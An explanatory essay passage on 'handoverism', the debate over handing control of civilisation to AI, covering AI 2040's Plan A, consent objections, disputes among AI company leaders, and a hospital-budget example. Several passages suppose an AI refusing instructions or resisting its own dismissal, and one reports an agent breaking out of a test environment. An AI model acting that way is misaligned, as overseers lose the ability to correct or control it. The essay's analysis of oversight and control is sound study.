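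Governments also found biological weapons easier to renounce because a plague can infect the army that releases it. Even leaders who trusted nobody else would have a similar reason to do without a superintelligence, but only if they thought it would be equally uncontrollable.

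## Should people choose to hand control to AI?

"Handoverism" is the view that people should deliberately let AI decide what becomes of civilisation. People would survive such a handover and might live longer and more comfortably than anyone does now. They could also lose their influence without anyone choosing that outcome, but that would not be a handover.

In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) writes that she found the idea of handing control to AI surprisingly common when she moved to San Francisco. A man who builds AI at a big company told her that permanent rule by a (hopefully kind) AI wasn't his preferred outcome, but he couldn't see an alternative once humanity had superintelligence, and he most feared that everyone would die. He was predicting a handover and ranking it above extinction, whereas other people want one.

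### The state as a service

Scott Alexander's essay *Against Against Handover* (Astral Codex Ten, October 2026) argues for handing control to AI. He treats the state as a service provider. People want safety, fair courts and good hospitals from a government, much as they want electricity from a power company, and they don't need to run the power company to get it. If an AI could provide all this far better than politicians do, insisting on human rule would mean worse services and probably more deaths.

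Most people also have very little control to give up. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that an average American voter had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. Someone who traded that chance for a government that could cure her mother's cancer would seem to have made a good bargain.

But voters together have power that none of them has alone, and that power affects how well their government serves them. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no working democracy with a free press has had a major famine, partly because rulers who let voters starve risk losing the next election. A power company's customers can complain to a regulator or change supplier, but people under a government that nobody can dismiss can do neither. Alexander could answer that an AI with the right values wouldn't need the threat of dismissal. That may be true,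 but then the argument depends on the AI's values, and the comparison with a power company adds little.

He describes five versions of handover, from a limited guardianship to an AI that arranges the world as it sees fit. Teslo quotes the fifth, which he calls "God". If people built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose its own direction, and humanity's, than give it orders. Teslo thinks he favours this version, though she isn't sure she has understood him.

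Those conditions make the conclusion hard to reject. If an AI really is wiser and kinder than everyone, it will make better choices than we do, just as Faggella's worthy successor is preferable by definition. Teslo asks how people could ever establish that an AI was so benevolent. They would have to judge a mind far beyond their own, and a mistake might be impossible to correct.

Some people would object to handing over control even if they knew the AI was good. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. An AI that valued freedom might let people govern themselves, so the fifth version could look much like democracy from day to day. But they would still be unfree in Pettit's sense, because the AI could change its mind. How much this matters depends on a person's values. Many people would accept a perfectly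 kind master who cured every disease, while others would feel they had become pets.

### What *AI 2040* would hand over

*AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, describes a limited guardianship in detail. It is mainly a recommendation, called Plan A. *AI 2040* predicts that without a change of course, companies will race to superintelligence, and people will then either go extinct or live under whoever controls the winning AIs.

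In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow down. They track nearly all the world's advanced chips and move them into data centres that both countries can inspect. Companies publish their AI research, so nobody gains much by racing in secret. According to the summary *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, each side can also disable or destroy the other's chips if the deal collapses. *AI 2040* compares Plan A with four alternatives: sabotage, a shorter slowdown, a race and a complete shutdown.

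Life would still change very quickly. The economy would roughly double every year, and by the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans would be in paid work, according to the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Everyone would receive a dividend from the AI economy instead of relying on wages.

Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains the handover in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In the mid-2030s, the two countries pause at AIs about as capable as the best human experts. They keep these AIs in heavily guarded data centres and use them to work out how to give AI the right values. Around 2040, once people are very certain they have succeeded, they hand over what he calls the sovereignty layer of government and keep the policy layer. The president still makes everyday decisions, but an AI controls the nuclear missiles and will refuse if someone attempts a coup and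 tries to launch them for no reason.

Alexander supports this because he thinks the main dangers by then would come from people. Leaders might break the treaty, build a secret AI or start a nuclear war, and a trustworthy AI with the final say could stop them. It could also remove the need to hurry. He says that if the AIs thought making superintelligence safe would take until 2100, people should give them that long.

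This is a much more modest proposal than a godlike ruler, and the missile example is persuasive. But the boundary between the layers is harder to draw in other cases. Suppose a president orders a nuclear launch because she believes an attack is under way, and the AI thinks the warning is false. Or suppose a president postpones an election during a war and half the country calls it a coup, in which case whoever decides whether it is one also decides who governs.

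The interview describes Plan A as keeping "the whole thing reversible", which is hard to reconcile with a guardian of this kind. An AI that the president could dismiss whenever she liked couldn't stop her from launching the missiles, but if nobody could dismiss it, the handover would be permanent. A compromise, modeled on how countries amend their constitutions, might require large majorities in several countries and a delay of a year or more before the AI could be removed. That would make removal difficult for a plotter but still possible for a public that had calmly changed its mind.

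### Consent

Teslo thinks most of the happy scenarios leave out democracy. She can't see what democracy would mean in a civilisation whose direction people no longer chose, or when most of humanity would get to consent. Consent matters here for some of the same reasons it matters when humans are replaced, even though nobody has to die in a handover. A handover would bind the people who voted against it and everyone born afterwards. Constitutions do this too, but later generations can change them.

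Jack Despain Zhou (2026) states his refusal in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, writing "I do not consent". He wrote the essay shortly before his daughter was born, because he didn't want her to grow up in a future designed by someone else.

Zhou also gives a reason to think Alexander's conditions are impossible to meet. One old hope, which Yudkowsky named "coherent extrapolated volition", is that an AI could work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, and then do it. Zhou replies that nobody has a single will to work out, because every person, society and AI is a coalition of competing wishes. Zhou adds that these conflicts are often productive, and that permanently settling them would create permanent losers, who would be right to reject the settlement.

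Zhou may be asking for too much when he says that no AI can be perfectly aligned. People trust judges with serious decisions even though judges have mixed motives too. But a higher court can overrule a judge, and voters can change the law she applies. Zhou's argument is therefore much stronger against giving an AI permanent power than against giving it power that people can take back. Suppose a country splits over whether parents may edit their children's genes. In a democracy, the losing side can try again at the next election, but under a permanent AI ruler it could only hope that the AI would reconsider.

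Zhou describes a talk in which every slide was full of words that Claude had obviously written, and he hears the same voice in videos and in articles people send him. This influence on how people express themselves could weaken their consent to AI control. If one company's AI helps most people write their arguments, a public debate about giving power to that AI wouldn't be fully independent of it, even if nobody meant to influence the result.

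An essay in Forethought's newsletter defends handing decisions to AIs that reflect carefully on moral questions. It argues that they would be more likely than people to find the right answers and less likely to commit a moral catastrophe. It responds to the worry that this would disenfranchise humans by arguing that digital minds may one day greatly outnumber people and have no rights at all. It suggests giving AIs basic political rights as one way to hand over power.

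This is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks conscious AIs are possible, since a government that denied the vote to most of the minds it governed would hardly be democratic. But a program can copy itself in minutes. If each mind had one vote, an AI that made a billion copies of itself could win any election in the United States, so giving AIs the vote without limiting copying might hand them complete control. Protecting AIs from cruelty wouldn't have this effect.

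### Who wants a handover?

In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Connor Williams (2026) reports that Teslo estimated that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover and that support is higher inside the AI companies. This is her own estimate, not a survey result. She had lived in San Francisco for three weeks when she wrote her essay, and people who talk freely to a writer about such ideas may not be typical. "Support" could also mean anything from wanting an AI to guard the missiles to wanting one to rule.

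Williams says that handover is extremely unpopular with the public. He is probably right, but poll results depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2021 IE University in Spain asked 2,769 people in 11 countries how they would feel about reducing the number of national legislators and giving those seats to an AI with access to their data. 51% of the Europeans were in favour, while 60% of the Americans were against. Some of those in favour may just have disliked their politicians. Humans would also have kept the remaining seats, so the proposal was much weaker than a handover.

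In a 2025 poll of 2,000 American adults, 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, commissioned the poll. The result suggests that people want control, but someone could give that answer and still accept an AI guardian once it had proved safe.

Polls on data centres are less relevant. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) cites a 2026 Reuters/Ipsos survey as a sign of the backlash. The survey found that 57% of Americans opposed building a data centre in their community, but many were worried about electricity bills, and people can object to a noisy building whatever they think about who should govern. A better poll would describe a particular power, such as stopping a nuclear launch or setting taxes,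 and ask whether AI should hold it and, separately, whether people should be able to take it back.

### The companies' quarrel

The leading AI companies began arguing publicly about handover in autumn 2026. On 22 October, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former White House adviser on AI, gave a lecture at Harvard about what he called the industry's "silent consensus". According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said the industry had largely accepted that AI would exceed human intelligence and increasingly run companies and governments. He said that people shared this view because it seemed inevitable to them, not because they thought it was good, and that he despised it.

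Ball's evidence against it was that if someone had described today's AI to its believers five or ten years ago, they would have expected far more unemployment than AI has caused. That is a good reason to distrust their timing, but it is weaker evidence about what will happen once AI can run a company without any people. Ball admitted that if such companies began to outcompete human ones, many basic principles of liberalism might have to be abandoned. He published a version of the lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), on OpenAI's website on 18 November and noted that the views were his own.

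Ball was giving his impression of the industry, and people in it disagree about whether he is right. *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Jan Leike, who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024, has disavowed the supposed consensus.

By early November, Sam Altman was making the same case for OpenAI. He said that people should always be in control of the future, according to Free Press Journal's *'People Should Always Be In Control Of The Future'*. Later that month, Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, responded to Anthropic's mathematical breakthrough by writing on X that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI".

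On 25 November the news site Axios brought Anthropic into the argument. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cited people familiar with internal discussions who said some employees had reached a consensus that humanity would safely hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. She also cited remarks by Dario Amodei. In February he said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In a 2024 essay he described one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward, perhaps guided by human values. Mills also reported that he had said people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions. A company spokesperson told her that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

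Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes and that nobody should sacrifice self-determination for efficiency or security. He thought the report had confused handing governance to AI, which he called "a terrible idea", with letting AI complete a particular job, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). He described his view of automating those jobs as mixed. He accepted that companies might need to limit how independently AI builds the next AI, and to slow some deployments while people adjust to losing jobs.

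He also accused some rival chief executives of repeating slogans about human control for commercial and political advantage while building much the same products. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, agreed with him about the slogans. Axios stood by its report. Castro notes that Altman had called a gradual handover of society a "terrible idea" at a conference that month, so the two men had condemned it in the same words.

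The reporting supports only the conclusion that some people at Anthropic favour giving authority to AI. The unnamed sources don't establish how many, and their opinions aren't company policy. Mowshowitz found Amodei's denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. The closest he found to a contrary statement was a 2023 company slide, which he doubts had full approval. Williams still doesn't believe the denial, because he thinks support for handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and because other leaders at Anthropic have been more explicit. The phrase "free will" also made the quarrel harder to follow, since people under an AI government would lose political power but could still make choices about their own lives.

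Driving a car is clearly a job, and deciding who gets what share of an economy is clearly governing. Amodei's distinction between the two is least useful for the work in between, which includes much of what officials do.

### A hospital budget

Suppose an AI allocates $10 billion a year among a region's hospitals, and at first its budgets save 400 more lives a year than the officials' budgets did. To set those budgets, the AI has to weigh a maternity ward in a remote town against a cancer unit in the city, and a year of life for a child against a year for someone of eighty. People are still governing if officials choose the weights and the AI only does the arithmetic, but an AI that chooses the weights itself is making policy, even if its contract describes the work as allocating money.

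Suppose that after some years the AI begins to favour treatments whose benefits show up quickly in its statistics. Its budgets then save 200 fewer lives a year than a competent human department's would. The officials could take the work back, but mistakes during the changeover would cause deaths. The table uses invented numbers to show how long it would take for the lives saved by better budgets to make up for those deaths.

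| Arrangement | Lives lost in the changeover | Time to make up the loss |
|---|---|---|
| The AI proposes a budget and officials decide | 20 | About five weeks |
| The AI's budget takes effect unless officials object | 200 | One year |
| The planning department has closed, and the AI also hires staff and buys drugs | 3,000 | 15 years |
| The AI may refuse instructions it thinks harmful | The AI could prevent the changeover | Perhaps never |

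The law might give officials the same power to dismiss the AI in the first three rows. But by the third row, a government facing an election in four years would be unlikely to use that power, so the delegation would have become permanent in practice without anyone deciding that it should. Moving to the last row would require a decision to hand over the region's hospitals.

Officials could prevent much of this by employing sixty planners, who at $200,000 each would cost 0.12% of the budget. The planners could draw up their own budget every year and run a few of the hospitals with it, so that somebody always knew how to do the work. They would also need figures that the AI hadn't compiled, or they might never notice the 200 extra deaths. A health minister under pressure to save money would be tempted to cut the planners, who would seem useless as long as the AI performed well.

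The same danger exists inside AI companies. If AI writes the code, runs the experiments and checks the results, engineers may lose the ability to build or judge the next model without it. Mowshowitz writes that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, wants companies to report to the government how much of this work they have automated. He also points out that people already delegate some decisions to AI, as he does when he uses it to write software. People can accept this kind of delegation and still oppose handing control to AI.

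### What else could people do?

Mowshowitz dislikes handover, but as far as he can tell, every alternative is either worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligence in the first place. He says most AI companies know that people don't want a handover, so they talk vaguely about democracy and hope that somebody, perhaps the AIs, will find a solution.

If a superintelligence decides for itself what to do, people have handed over control. If it obeys one company or government, a few people have power over everyone else, which *AI 2040* treats as almost as serious a danger as extinction. If many superintelligences serve many owners, competition rewards the owners who interfere least. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon", quoted by Mowshowitz, makes a similar point. He writes that it is easy to oppose handover in principle, but that for decades the organisations that gave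 more of themselves to machines have been the ones that succeeded.

The value of keeping the right to take power back from an AI depends on whether people could use it. Suppose there is a 5% chance that an AI turns out badly, with a loss of 100 units, and a 20% chance that an ambitious leader dismisses a good AI for bad reasons, with a loss of 20. If dismissal always works, the right prevents an expected loss of 5 units and causes one of 4, so it is worth keeping. If a bad AI could successfully resist dismissal half the time, the right would prevent an expected loss of only 2.5 units and would no longer be worth keeping. This example compares only giving an AI power with and without the right to take it back. Someone who expected the AI to resist would have a good reason not to give it power at all.

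A "corrigible" AI, researchers' term for one that willingly accepts correction, would help. But its makers would have to be sure it would stay corrigible as it grew more capable, and somebody would still have to decide whose corrections it accepted.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak wants people to stay in control by monitoring AIs closely and keeping trustworthy ones ahead of the rest. Mowshowitz praises his account but notes that it requires a cap on the speed of progress, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

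OpenAI proposed something similar on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. They want companies to agree on limits to how much smarter than people AI can become. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, but companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. They argue that even a perfectly aligned AI may be beyond our control if it is "vastly beyond our understanding" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). This argument would rule out Alexander's godlike AI as well as a hostile one.

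In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI says it temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models in September after an AI agent broke out of a closed test environment. The company argues that AI companies must follow the same rules because a cautious one would otherwise fall behind. It suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain about each word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words.

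Perplexity is easy to calculate, but it is an odd measure of how far AI is ahead of people. Redwood Research found in 2022 that even small language models that could do hardly any useful work predicted the next word better than people did. A model can also become more capable without predicting text better, if its makers train it to use tools or run a million copies of it. OpenAI does say that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which is more relevant but harder to quantify.

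The statement doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen if one didn't. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh on a proposal offered as a starting point, but the criticism will be fair if nobody fills the gaps. A company that wanted to pass a threshold would have a strong incentive to call its own safeguards adequate, so somebody else would have to judge them.

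Refusing to build superintelligence might be unstable too, and Plan A proposes a delay rather than a permanent stop partly because it expects any treaty to weaken with time. But a temporary arrangement can still be worth making. If limits held for twenty years, people could learn a great deal about which AIs deserved trust. They could still hand over control at the end, a point Christiano made about choosing a successor.
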